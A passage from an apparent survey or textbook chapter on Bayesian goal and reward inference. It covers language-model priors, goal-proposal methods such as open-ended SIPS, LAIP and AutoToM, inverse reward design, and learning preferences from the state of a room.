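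The prior was still useful alongside data. When Renda and colleagues combined o4-mini's prior with the same 30 samples, the result beat the samples alone 82% of the time for finance and 71% for salaries, but only 50% for health. These figures apply only indirectly to goal inference, because a population average is easier to define than one person's goals.

### How wide to make the prior

Arcanjo and colleagues set the width of the Gaussian by hand because both ways of getting it from the language model failed. One was to ask for a plausible range for each quantity. The other was to ask the same question eight times, with different wording and random seeds, and use the spread of the answers. The table gives the log-loss of each prior on Swissmetro, where lower is better:

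| Width of the prior | No choices | 1 choice | 3 choices | 6 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated ranges | 0.883 | 0.877 | 0.862 | 0.842 |
| Stated ranges × 4 | 0.908 | 0.848 | 0.769 | 0.703 |
| Stated ranges × 16 | 0.975 | 0.841 | 0.699 | 0.618 |
| Spread of eight answers | 0.821 | 0.809 | 0.786 | 0.765 |
| Standard deviation of 1 | 0.853 | 0.783 | 0.689 | 0.624 |

With the stated ranges, the observer learned almost nothing from six choices. Arcanjo and colleagues had to widen the ranges about 16-fold before the observer learned as fast as it did with the fixed width. Since halving a prior's width quadruples its weight, a prior 16 times too narrow gets 256 times the weight it should. If the standard deviation in the Swissmetro example were divided by 16, the traveller's decision to take the train would lower the estimated price of an hour from 30 francs to 29.9, instead of to 4.

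The spread of repeated answers fails for a different reason. When a language model is asked eight times what a commuter in her forties typically wants, it gives similar estimates. Their spread shows how much the wording and the random seed affect the answer. The observer needs to know how much such commuters differ from one another, and repeated estimates of the typical case contain little information about that. This prior had the best log-loss in the table before any choices were observed and predicted 70% of choices correctly, so the estimates themselves were reasonable. However, the observer was far too slow to abandon them when a user was unusual.

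Survey data supplies the missing information about how much people differ and which preferences go together. Arcanjo and colleagues tested this by keeping the language model's estimates as the centre of the prior and taking the spread and correlations from the hierarchical model. This made almost no difference at cold start, but the observer then learned faster on every dataset except Swissmetro. On credit cards, accuracy after 11 choices rose from 70.9% to 77.5%, close to the hierarchical model's 77.9%. However, a survey that can provide the spread can usually provide the centre too. With 25 or more surveyed users, the survey's own estimates gave a log-loss at least as good as the language model's on every dataset.

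Renda and colleagues also found only a weak relationship between language models' confidence and their accuracy, but there are exceptions. When Capstick and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about heart disease, it gave many coefficients a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This is the uninformed prior, a sensible answer for a model with no useful information to add.

### Sampling the prior through repeated guesses

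Another way to find the width is to infer it from the language model's guesses about particular cases. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, adapted a method that psychologists use on people. To find GPT-4's prior for how long men live, they proceeded as follows:

1. Tell the model a man's current age, and ask how long he will live.
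2. Pick a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan.
3. Ask the same question about a man of the new age, and repeat.

If the model is Bayesian, each answer is a random draw from its posterior given the age in the prompt. The chain is then a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. The influence of the starting age gradually fades, and the predicted lifespans become draws from the prior. Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each quantity and used the final answers to estimate the whole distribution. By eye, GPT-4's priors for causes and effects and for coin flips resembled those earlier studies had found in people. The prior for causes also correlated better with GPT-4's other causal judgements than a uniform prior did, although its average error was slightly larger for causes that prevent an effect.

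The method depends on the model sampling its answers from its posterior. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) re-examines this assumption by distinguishing models that do this from models that answer deterministically. In each round of the coin-flip experiment, GPT-4 saw ten flips and estimated the coin's chance of heads, which then became the chance of heads for the next ten flips. Over the rounds, its estimates moved toward 0 and 1, which suggests a prior that most coins are heavily biased. But a deterministic model with no such prior, which just reported the share of heads it had seen, would produce a similar pattern. Once it saw ten heads in a round, it would answer 1 and see only heads from then on. More than half of such runs would get stuck at 0 or 1 within 12 rounds.

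Capstick and colleagues estimated the prior that GPT-3.5 implicitly used when predicting from examples, and found that it differed from the prior the model gave when prompted for one. The implicit prior was usually centred close to zero, as if the model were not using its background knowledge. An observer may therefore get different priors from the same language model depending on how it elicits them.

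### When the prior misleads

An overconfident prior does the most harm when its centre is also wrong. Bayley, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Jump Start or False Start?*, studied this with a bandit, a program that recommends one of several options and adjusts according to whether the person wanted it. They first trained the bandit on choices a language model made in the role of survey respondents, then ran it on the real respondents' choices. They compared how often it picked the wrong option with how often a bandit that started untrained did.

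In a survey about COVID-19 vaccines, 10,000 simulated choices from GPT-4o reduced these mistakes by 11.5%. Bayley and colleagues then corrupted the simulated choices by reversing some of them:

| Share of choices reversed | Change in mistakes, 1,000 simulated choices | Change in mistakes, 10,000 simulated choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −7.8% | −11.5% |
| 30% | −4.2% | −7.5% |
| 40% | −2.2% | −3.0% |
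| 50% | +3.9% | +7.8% |
| 70% | +7.9% | +32.4% |

Using ten times as many simulated choices added less than four points of benefit when the choices were intact, but lost 24 points when most were reversed. The number of simulated choices sets the width of the prior, but 10,000 answers from one language model provide far less evidence than 10,000 independent observations. An observer who treats them as independent counts the same opinion many times. This overcounting also explains the harm when 50% of the choices are reversed. They then favour neither option, so the bandit starts out confident that people have no preferences.

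Replacing simulated choices with random ones did much less damage than reversing them. Even with 70% replaced, the bandit did about as well as one without training, or better. With two options, a random replacement matches the original choice half the time, so replacing 70% has the same effect on average as reversing 35%, and the prior still helped at that level.

A language model's prior can be worse than none, even when no errors have been deliberately added to it. In a survey about holiday destinations, the bandit made slightly more mistakes after training on uncorrupted choices from Alibaba's Qwen 3 than it did without a prior. The increase was 1.4% with 1,000 choices and 2.4% with 3,000.

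Bayley and colleagues trace both results to one quantity, the distance between the coefficients learned from simulated choices and the true ones. This distance gives more weight to differences that the simulated choices cover well, since the bandit's estimates are most certain there. In all three of their surveys, four language models ranked in the same order by this distance as by how much they helped. But calculating the distance requires real choices, so an observer cannot use it as a warning at cold start. A check can also go out of date, since simulated choices from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo about nine months older had given larger improvements.

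### Priors over rewards for robots

In inverse reinforcement learning, a language model can supply a prior about which parts of a situation matter. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, taught a robot arm to carry a mug the way a person wanted. Nineteen numbers describe the arm and the objects around it, and a few demonstrations fit many reward functions that depend on irrelevant numbers. GPT-4o marks which numbers are relevant to an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop".

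Hwang and colleagues compared two ways of using these marks. A hard mask deletes the numbers marked irrelevant, which amounts to assigning zero prior probability to any reward that uses them. A soft mask adds a penalty whenever random changes to those numbers alter the learned reward, so strong evidence from the demonstrations can still override the penalty. With GPT-4o's imperfect marks, the hard mask did poorly, especially with more demonstrations, while the soft mask remained reliable. On average, a method that used the instruction without a mask needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match the soft mask's performance.

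Behaviour can also improve the prior. If the person says only "Stay away", a second language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path and infers which object the person was avoiding. Its suggestions included the right instruction 76% of the time.

A language model can also write the entire reward function. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) treats such a function as a prior and learns a correction to it from preference data. On Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, the language model's reward function was the best of the three priors tested. On simulated walking tasks, it included the right quantities (forward speed, upright posture and torso height) but, as with the utility coefficients, weighted them badly, so much so that it favoured not moving. The correction first had to cancel this preference, and learning was slower than with a simple reward for keeping the torso upright.

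Other methods use a language model to propose possible goals or rewards, then use the data to weigh them. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes reward functions as code, and an evolutionary search refines them against an expert's behaviour. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, have a language model propose an agent's possible goals, rewards and costs from a written description, but give every possibility the same prior probability.

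## Generating candidate goals from stored knowledge

Ranking goals with Bayes' rule requires a list of candidates. In most of the examples so far, a researcher wrote that list. This becomes impractical in Block Words, a game in which an observer watches someone stack lettered blocks and guesses the word. Nine to eleven blocks can spell between about 150 and 800 English words. An observer who checks them all has to work out how an agent would spell each one, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of words.

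When people infer someone's goal, they probably consider only a few possibilities rather than hundreds. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* proposes that they draw these candidates from memory, using their knowledge of which subgoals tend to go together. For example, someone who sees a person boil a kettle thinks of tea without considering everything else that people do in kitchens. The observer then tests each candidate against the person's actions.

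### Proposing goals and checking them

The paper turns this idea into a method called open-ended Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS). It extends the planning model of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, which kept a set of weighted guesses but took them from a fixed list. After each action, the new version does the following:

1. Propose N new goals, based on what the agent has achieved so far. In Block Words, the program picks a partly built word, usually the one the agent has just added to, and completes it using statistics on which letters go together in English.
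2. Work out how an agent with each new goal would have acted from the start, and weight the goal by how well it explains all the actions so far.
3. Multiply the weight of each older candidate by the probability of the latest action under that goal.
4. Draw N candidates from the whole set in proportion to their weights, and merge any duplicates. Goals with low weights tend to drop out here.

Suppose the agent puts "i" on a tower that already reads "nk", which brings the word "pink" to mind. Then the agent stacks "t" on top of "p". This move is improbable if the goal is "pink", because someone spelling that word would have moved the "p" to the tower instead of covering it with a block they now have to remove. So "pink" loses most of its weight in step 3 and will probably drop out in step 4, even though it is still a natural way to complete "ink".

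Step 2 goes back to the first action, so a goal that comes to mind late is compared with earlier candidates on the same actions. If the list of candidates were fixed, a goal missing from it would keep its prior of zero.

### Dividing by the proposal probability

The weight of a newly proposed goal g is:

weight = P(g) × P(actions | g) / Q(g)

Q(g) is the probability of retrieving goal g from memory as a candidate. Without division by Q(g), stored associations would count twice, once in the prior and again in how often each goal is retrieved.

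Suppose a guest is equally likely to want tea or coffee, but the observer's memory proposes tea nine times in ten. The guest then does something that has a probability of 0.6 if they want coffee and 0.2 if they want tea. The right probability for coffee is 75%. With nine proposals of tea and one of coffee, the total weights are:

| | Tea | Coffee | Probability of coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the division | 9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9 | 1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 25% |
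| With the division | 0.9 / 0.9 = 1 | 0.3 / 0.1 = 3 | 75% |

Suppose the prior also favoured tea by nine to one, perhaps because it came from the same memories. Leaving out the division would then give starting odds of 81 to 1. The waiter made the same mistake by counting the sales record twice.

Another way to avoid the mistake is to remove duplicates and give each distinct goal its prior probability. How often memory produces a goal then doesn't matter, as long as it produces it at least once.

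The division makes the weights right on average over many runs, but a single run can be far off. With ten proposals, there is a 35% chance that none is coffee, and the observer then has no coffee candidate to weight.

### Guessing words from blocks

The researchers compared the method with the guesses of 100 people. There were 16 scenarios, and each person watched eight. The animation paused at several points so that people could type in any words they thought likely and remove those they no longer believed. The scenarios came in four kinds:

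- In some, the agent built the word more or less in order, so completing the visible letters was enough.
- In others, some completions fitted the letters but not the moves, as "pink" does.
- In garden-path scenarios, the first moves seemed to spell one word but turned out to be preparation for another.
- The rest had long or uncommon words as goals, such as "chump" and "banish".

The table compares open-ended SIPS with exact inference, which considers every possible word from the start, and with completion alone, which proposes words but never checks them against the moves. The overlap score is 1 if a model and the average person spread their guesses identically, 0.33 if their distributions share half their probability, and 0 if they have no words in common.

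| Method | Overlap with people | Average probability of the true word | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | 0.31 | 15% | 7.3 |
| Open-ended SIPS, 2 candidates | 0.35 | 18% | 0.08 |
| Open-ended SIPS, 50 candidates | 0.34 | 18% | 0.95 |
| Completion alone, 2 candidates | 0.30 | 15% | under 0.01 |
| Completion alone, 50 candidates | 0.32 | 15% | under 0.01 |

One half of the participants scored 0.44 against the other half, so even the best model left much of their behaviour unexplained. The differences between models are small, and the researchers had tuned the settings to raise this score. The clearest evidence comes from the scenarios with words like "pink", where people and open-ended SIPS both gave the true word considerably more probability than completion alone did. This suggests that people check their guesses against the moves.

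People's errors are further evidence of how they find candidates. In one garden-path scenario, the early moves suggested "atom" and "custom", and people still favoured these words at the eighth step. Open-ended SIPS with two candidates made the same error. With more candidates, it tended to avoid the error because it proposed new words at every step. Completion alone made a different mistake, as it kept no record of earlier guesses and followed the latest move.

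In the "chump" scenario, the moves suggested "jump" and "hump", and most people did not think of "chump" until the last of twelve steps. Exact inference gave it a substantial probability by the tenth step, despite its low prior. New evidence can immediately raise the probability of a goal with a low prior, but only if the observer has already thought of that goal.

The model fitted people poorly when its prior used raw word frequencies from everyday text. Flattening the frequencies improved the fit, which suggests that people expect a wider range of words in a word game than in ordinary writing. Stored knowledge from one setting can therefore be too narrow for another.

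### A language model inside the inverse planner

Letter statistics are no help in guessing what someone wants for lunch. Gelpí and colleagues used a language model instead, in a method called LLM-augmented inverse planning (LAIP). The language model does most of the work:

1. It writes a list of hypotheses about what the agent wants. It can also supply their prior probabilities.
2. At each step, it receives a description of the agent's situation, including what the agent can see. For each hypothesis in turn, it estimates how likely the agent is to take each possible action.
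3. Once the agent has acted, ordinary code applies Bayes' rule to these estimates. The posterior becomes the prior for the next step.

The main test adapts a food-truck experiment by Baker and colleagues. An agent walks through a row of rooms with a Chinese, a Mexican and a Japanese restaurant, and can tell whether a restaurant is open only once it comes into view. The agent passes the Chinese restaurant, goes on until it sees that the Japanese one is closed, then turns back and eats Chinese food. It could have eaten Mexican food instead, so it probably prefers Japanese to Chinese and Chinese to Mexican.

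This order, the correct one, was among GPT-4o's twenty hypotheses, each of which started at 5%. LAIP raised its probability to 48.4%. When GPT-4o had to estimate the posterior itself, it gave this order 11.9% after reasoning step by step (chain-of-thought prompting) and 1.2% when answering directly, which was lower than before it saw the evidence.

If the Japanese restaurant is open, the same walk supports a different conclusion, because the agent turned away from a meal it could have had. LAIP lowered the probability of the Japanese-first hypothesis to 0.3% and gave 41.8% to three hypotheses about weak or changeable preferences. The direct answer gave those three 12.6%.

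Gelpí and colleagues then compared seven language models with an ideal Bayesian observer on ten different walks. The table shows the correlation between their posteriors for five of the models:

| Language model | LAIP | LAIP, with the language model applying Bayes' rule | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.96 | 0.92 | −0.10 |
| LLaMA 3-70B | 0.74 | 0.52 | −0.10 |
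| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| LLaMA 3-8B | 0.55 | 0.30 | −0.11 |

GPT-4o could do the arithmetic when given the prior and likelihoods. Its direct answers failed because it had not worked out what the agent would do under each hypothesis. The weaker models also needed code for the arithmetic, and even then their likelihoods limited their accuracy.

A more open-ended test involved a simulated colleague called Alice, who likes Thai and Indian food, among other things. She ate Thai food at one of four lunches. At the others she ate something else, for reasons such as being in a small town with few restaurants or feeling ill. LAIP gave Thai and Indian food a combined probability of 37.1%, compared with 4.7% in the direct answer. The direct answer put 62.2% on three hypotheses about comfort food, cheap meals and home cooking, as if Alice had chosen freely each time.

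Indian food rose to 18.5% although Alice never ate any. This increase must come from the language model's estimate of what people who like Indian food eat when they eat other food. It happened to be right. The list also contained two hypotheses about comfort food. Under equal priors, such near-duplicates would give one idea twice the probability of each of the others. The program could not merge them as it merges two copies of "pink".

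For each lunch, the language model also had to list what else Alice might have eaten. An observer needs these alternatives because an action is evidence only in comparison with them. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) uses a language model to generate the alternatives and rate each one's desirability, risk and effort, and uses a separate cognitive model for the inference. It points out that considering only a few relevant alternatives also makes this a more plausible account of how people reason.

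GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models answer some of these questions well without help. In *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, on two-option questions about people searching for objects in an apartment. Answering directly, GPT-5.4 got 98% of the questions about beliefs right, compared with 56% for GPT-4o. On questions about goals, it got 50% answering directly, no better than guessing, and 91% with their inference method, PIP-ToM.

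### How other methods divide the work

LAIP considers the same kind of hypothesis at every step. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also uses the language model to select which mental states are relevant. In one example, a florist starts making a bouquet, unaware that a monkey has damaged the roses. AutoToM's first model includes only the state of the roses, what she saw and what she believes, and gives a 50% chance that she thinks they are fresh. AutoToM can then add her goal and her action. Someone making an anniversary bouquet would be unlikely to use roses she knew were damaged, so the florist's action is evidence that she thinks they are fresh.

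AutoToM starts with the agent's latest action. It adds mental states, then earlier actions, until the posterior is certain enough, and applies a small penalty for each extra mental state. A language model, GPT-4o, estimates every probability. Across five sets of questions, AutoToM answered 81% correctly, compared with 63% for GPT-4o alone.

The stopping rule favours certainty even when the answer is wrong, so a confident mistake about the latest action can end the search before AutoToM uses earlier ones. Yet accuracy fell when Zhang and colleagues made it use every action. With accurate likelihoods, an irrelevant action would have a likelihood ratio of one and would not change the inference, so the drop suggests that small errors in the language model's estimates build up over a long sequence.

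Ying and colleagues give the language model less to do in their method, Language-Informed Rational Agent Synthesis (LIRAS). It translates written instructions into formal rules for the environment, lists the agent's possible goals, and converts pictures into symbols. A conventional planner then works out the likelihoods. To find out how much the planner contributes, they also had the language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, answer from the same rules and symbols. The table shows correlations with people's judgements, and includes OpenAI's o3, a larger model trained to reason, for comparison:

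| Task | LIRAS | Same rules, language model answers | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks, desires | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Astronaut collecting packages, rewards | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Astronaut crossing terrain, costs | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.80 |
| Maze with gems, single-use keys | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Maze with gems, reusable keys | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.52 |

The two maze tasks use the same pictures with different written rules. In one picture, the agent walks toward a blue key. With single-use keys, people thought it wanted gem B, because an agent after any other gem would have taken a closer key. With reusable keys, the blue key also opens the way to gem A, and people rated A and B about equally likely. LIRAS's ratings matched people's in both versions. o3 rated A and B about equally with single-use keys, but with reusable keys, o3 and the other models tested rated B alone as the most likely.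 The tests hardly required LIRAS to generate candidate goals itself, because they used small grid worlds with clearly stated rules and a few named gems.

PIP-ToM, the method of Liao and colleagues, focuses on which events may count as evidence. It keeps a separate record of what each person saw, heard and did. Someone who walks past a cabinet containing a magazine may still want the magazine if they don't know it is there. PIP-ToM then adjusts the score a language model gives each hypothesis. Supporting events multiply the score by more than one, contradicting events multiply it by less than one, and irrelevant events leave it unchanged.

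Liao and colleagues tested the separate records with 50 stories in which someone moves an object, either in front of a character or out of sight. When the character had not seen the move, PIP-ToM with GPT-4o identified the character's belief correctly 99% of the time with the records but only 22% of the time without them. In all 78 errors without the records, it gave the object's real location. In the apartment questions, removing the records also lowered accuracy on goals from 90% to 76%, and removing the rules about what each event can support lowered it to 71%.

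The language model's scores already reflect the events, so the adjustments may count the same evidence twice. Liao and colleagues call the adjustments heuristic and say the final scores are not necessarily calibrated probabilities. They test only which answer ranks first.

This is how the five methods divide the work:

| Method | From stored knowledge | From behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended SIPS | Word and letter statistics propose goals and set the prior | A planner computes how well each goal explains the moves |
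| LAIP | A language model supplies hypotheses, sometimes priors, and the probability of each action | The action the agent took selects which of those probabilities to use |
| AutoToM | A language model chooses the mental states, proposes values for them and estimates every probability | Recent actions, and earlier ones if the answer is still uncertain |
| LIRAS | A language model supplies the rules and possible goals, with equal priors | A planner computes the likelihood of the observed path |
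| PIP-ToM | A language model scores the hypotheses, and hand-written rules say what each event can support | Only events that are accessible to the person in question and relevant to the claim |

The question sets used to test AutoToM and PIP-ToM mostly supply the possible answers. High scores on them are evidence that a method can weigh the goals it is given, but only weak evidence that it would have generated the right one itself.

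### When the prior and the likelihood share an error

In LAIP and AutoToM, one language model can supply both the hypotheses and the likelihoods. Gelpí and colleagues warn that the model may propose stereotyped hypotheses, which the method then entrenches. Observed behaviour normally corrects a wrong prior because the likelihoods come from a sound model of the agent. But if the likelihoods contain the same mistaken association as the prior, further observation strengthens the mistake.

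Suppose a language model wrongly associates guests of a certain age with tea. In fact they are equally likely to want coffee, but the model gives prior odds of 4 to 1 for tea. The guest then fills the kettle, takes down a mug and does other things that are equally likely for either drink. Because of the same association, the model judges each of these actions twice as likely for a tea drinker. The probability of tea should stay at 50%, but becomes:

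| Uninformative actions seen | Error in the prior only | Error in the likelihood only | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 80% | 67% | 89% |
| 3 | 80% | 89% | 97% |
| 5 | 80% | 97% | 99% |

The error in the likelihood grows with every action. It also hides real evidence, so an action that should double the odds of coffee would look neutral. If the prior and the likelihood came from separate sources, their errors might sometimes cancel, but errors from the same association bias the result in the same direction.

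It is unclear how often this happens, but Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, found that the likelihoods can be unstable. They asked GPT-4o which of two containers a character would open, one close by and one across the room, for 243 combinations of the containers' contents and the character's beliefs and tastes in fruit. They then asked equivalent questions about two film screenings, one starting in 5 minutes and the other in 90. A consistent model of behaviour would give matching answers, but the correlation between the two sets of predictions was only 0.48. When GPT-4o instead used an action to infer what the character liked, the correlation was 0.18.

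Muchovej and colleagues also applied Bayes' rule to GPT-4o's own action predictions and compared the results with the desires and beliefs the model inferred directly. They did not agree well in either setting. This supports LAIP's decision to apply Bayes' rule outside the language model, but the predictions used in the rule still depend on how the story is told. The study tested only one version of GPT-4o, in November 2024.

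A language model can also fail to distinguish between goals. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples in which a model is shown one block placed on another and responds that this single action cannot favour any of the listed goals. Some of those goals may require that arrangement, so the action should count in their favour. Treating the action as equally likely under every goal leaves the posterior equal to the prior.

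One safeguard is to get the likelihoods from somewhere else. Open-ended SIPS and LIRAS use a planner, which has no associations between age and tea, although in LIRAS a language model still writes the rules that the planner follows. Another is to train the likelihoods on behaviour. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, trained a small language model on the actions of simulated people in 1,000 household videos. They then used the change that training had made to correct a much larger model:

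corrected probability ∝ large model × (small model after training / small model before training)

The larger model contributes general knowledge, and the ratio contributes what the small one learned about how these agents act. The method answered 81% of the apartment questions correctly. Size alone helped little, since without this training a Llama model with 8 billion parameters got 65% and one with 405 billion got 69%. The training videos and the test questions came from the same household simulator, so the correction may not carry over to real people.

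A robot working with someone can also ask what they want. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a robot that infers goals from a person's actions and words, without a fixed list to choose from. It asks a question when the information it expects to gain is worth the interruption. If the guest answers "coffee", the robot no longer has to guess from their age why they are filling the kettle.

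## Combining a stated objective with behaviour that disagrees with it

Suppose the guest answers "coffee" and then reaches for the tea, which suggests a different goal. Engineers face the same conflict when people's current behaviour disagrees with a reward function that someone wrote earlier or that a program inferred from older data. Most methods treat the statement as one more action, and the observer considers which goals would have made someone likely to say or write it. This allows later behaviour to correct the observer's view of the goal, which would be impossible if the statement defined the goal, and it still uses what is often the most direct evidence available.

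### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to written reward functions. In its example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function with only dirt and grass in mind. The robot later meets lava, which her function does not penalise, and if it takes the function literally, it drives straight through.

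Their method assumes that Alice tends to write reward functions that produce good behaviour, by her true standards, in the environment she had in mind:

P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̃)

Here w* is the list of true reward weights, w̃ is the list Alice wrote, and M is the environment she wrote it for. φ̃ counts what the robot would encounter in M if it followed w̃, such as steps on grass, so w* · φ̃ is the true value of the resulting behaviour. The rationality parameter β now describes how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives:

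P(w* | w̃, M) ∝ P(w*) × exp(β w* · φ̃) / Z(w*)

Z(w*) adds up the same exponential for every reward function that Alice might have written.

A small invented case shows how this works. In the training environment, the robot can take six steps, two of them on grass, or eight steps on dirt. Each step costs 1. Alice writes a penalty of 3 for each step on grass, so the robot takes the dirt route. Suppose that half of the reward functions she might have written lead to each route, and that β = 1. The table shows how likely she was to write one that leads to the dirt route:

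| True penalty for a step on grass | True value of dirt route | True value of grass route | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | −6 | 0.12 |
| 1 | −8 | −8 | 0.50 |
| 3 | −8 | −12 | 0.98 |
| 10 | −8 | −26 | 1.00 |

Alice's penalty of 3 is good evidence that the true penalty is more than zero, but it hardly distinguishes 3 from 10, because she would be happy with the dirt route in either case. No route in the training environment crosses lava, so the lava entry of φ̃ is zero whatever she wrote. Every lava penalty has the same likelihood, so the posterior for that penalty equals the prior, and the robot does not infer from the missing penalty that lava is harmless.

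A robot that maximises the average reward ignores this uncertainty, because it plans with the mean of the posterior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead drew a set of reward functions from the posterior and chose the path with the highest worst-case reward across them. In simulated worlds where 5% of the ground was lava, this robot entered lava much less often than one that followed the written reward. The method also helped when the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each square. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The robot following the written reward did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for a target. The robot planning for the worst case had a harder inference problem, because it had to explain behaviour planned from the labels, which are not a linear function of the measurements.

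A robot that is pessimistic about everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The method also treats Alice's errors as random, so it could infer the wrong objective when a designer makes the same mistake every time. The experiments did not include human designers.

Z(w*) is hard to compute because the observer has to solve a planning problem for every reward function that Alice might have written. In one approximation, the observer runs the robot on w̃ in the training environment, treats the resulting behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times, and applies ordinary IRL. This puts statements and behaviour on a common scale, so at β = 5 a written reward counts as much as five demonstrations, all from the environment it was written for.

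Two follow-ups to inverse reward design collect more information from the designer. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues ask the designer to choose between reward functions, using the comparisons that should reveal most about the true reward. This did substantially better in new environments than the original method. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the observer treats each as an observation of the same true reward. If one environment contains lava, the reward written for that environment is evidence about the lava penalty.

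### Preferences left in the surroundings

A written reward usually leaves out some of what a person wants, and a robot can infer some of it from the state of a room, even if it has never seen anyone act there. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that Alice sends to a purple door. A vase stands in the way, and her instruction doesn't mention it. But Alice has been walking around the room and might well have broken the vase by now if she didn't care about vases, so the fact that it is intact suggests she does.

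Their method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), treats the current state s₀ as the end of a path that nobody observed:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ_paths P(path | θ)

θ is Alice's reward function, and the sum covers every T-step path she could have taken to reach s₀. A softmax rule gives the probability of each path. RLSP finds the most probable θ, which the robot then combines with the stated reward.

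Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with the stated reward alone and with two general penalties for side effects. One penalises any change to the room, and the other penalises making states harder to reach. The table shows which methods produced the desired behaviour in five small simulated worlds:

| Test | Stated reward alone | Penalty for any change | Penalty for states made harder to reach | RLSP |
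|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the way to the door | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid a moving toy train | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pick apples, with a stated reward of zero | No | No | No | Yes |
| Put a battery in the train, which the stated reward omits | No | No | No | Yes |
| Avoid a vase far from Alice's usual route | No | Yes | Yes | No |

In the second test, the robot that penalised any change immediately broke the train to stop it moving. RLSP failed the last test because Alice would never have gone near the vase, so the fact that it was intact was no evidence that she cared about it. When Alice's starting position was unknown, the inference also covered routes that passed the vase, and the robot avoided the vase.

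What RLSP can infer from the room depends on T, the time Alice is assumed to have spent there. An intact vase is stronger evidence that Alice avoids breaking vases after 100 steps than after two. But if she picked only two apples in 100 steps, she can't have wanted them much. When T was set too high, RLSP therefore still learned what to avoid, but its inferences about which tasks to perform were weaker. When T was too low, its inferences about both were uncertain. In either case, performance fell toward that of the stated reward alone, but not below it.

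### A weighted sum or a prior

The inferred reward and the stated reward tend to conflict. A reward inferred from the current state favours leaving things as they are, whereas Alice gives an instruction because she wants something to change. Shah and colleagues combined the two with a weighted sum:

θ_final = θ_inferred + λ θ_stated

The weight λ matters a great deal. Suppose the robot has three options, with these invented values:

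| Option | Inferred reward | Stated reward | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay where it is | 0 | 0 | λ is below 0.2 |
| Walk around the vase | −0.2 | 1.0 | λ is between 0.2 and 2 |
| Walk through the vase and arrive sooner | −1.2 | 1.5 | λ is above 2 |

If the weight on the stated objective is too small, the robot ignores its instruction, and if it is too large, the robot breaks the vase. Shah and colleagues tuned the weight for each method they tested, including the two general penalties. They could do this because they knew the true reward, which an observer in a real room does not know.

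The alternative is to use the stated reward as a prior. The observer places a Gaussian with standard deviation σ around θ_stated, runs RLSP with that prior, and uses the result directly. Shah and colleagues point out that the prior is false, even though this method looks more principled. The prior implies that the reward behind Alice's past behaviour is probably close to her instruction, but her instruction predictably differs from that reward. The observer needs the prior anyway, because without it the final reward would not include the task.

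They compared the two approaches in the vase, train and battery worlds by varying the width of the prior. For the weighted sum, they kept λ at 1 and varied the width of a prior centred on zero. A wider prior lets the inferred reward grow, which has the same effect as a smaller λ. The two approaches performed very similarly, with some evidence that the weighted sum was slightly more robust. The weighted sum also works when the two rewards depend on different features.

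A short calculation suggests why the results were so close. If the evidence from the room were also Gaussian, with centre θ_room and variance s² for every feature, the centre of the posterior would be proportional to:

θ_room + (s² / σ²) θ_stated

Multiplying a whole reward function by a constant does not change which actions are best, so this is the weighted sum with λ = s²/σ². Choosing σ by hand is therefore another way of choosing λ. The Bayesian version has an advantage only if the observer has evidence about σ, for example from earlier cases where people's instructions differed from what they turned out to want.

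### When two confident sources conflict

The weighted sum and the Gaussian prior both produce a compromise, which can be worse than using either source alone. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always chooses cake. Perhaps she said it to impress her friends, or perhaps she wants to eat healthily and gives in when she sees the cake. An observer that trusts her words will be confident that she wants toast, while one that trusts her choices will be confident that she wants cake. At least one of them has a wrong model of Alice, but the available evidence doesn't show which.

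Another example has two features, price and time. Alice can choose from four flights: $1 and 9 hours, $2 and 5 hours, $6 and 2 hours, or $9 and 1 hour. She says she wants the shortest flight, which gives weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. Her past choices favour cheap flights, which gives weights of −9 per dollar and −1 per hour.

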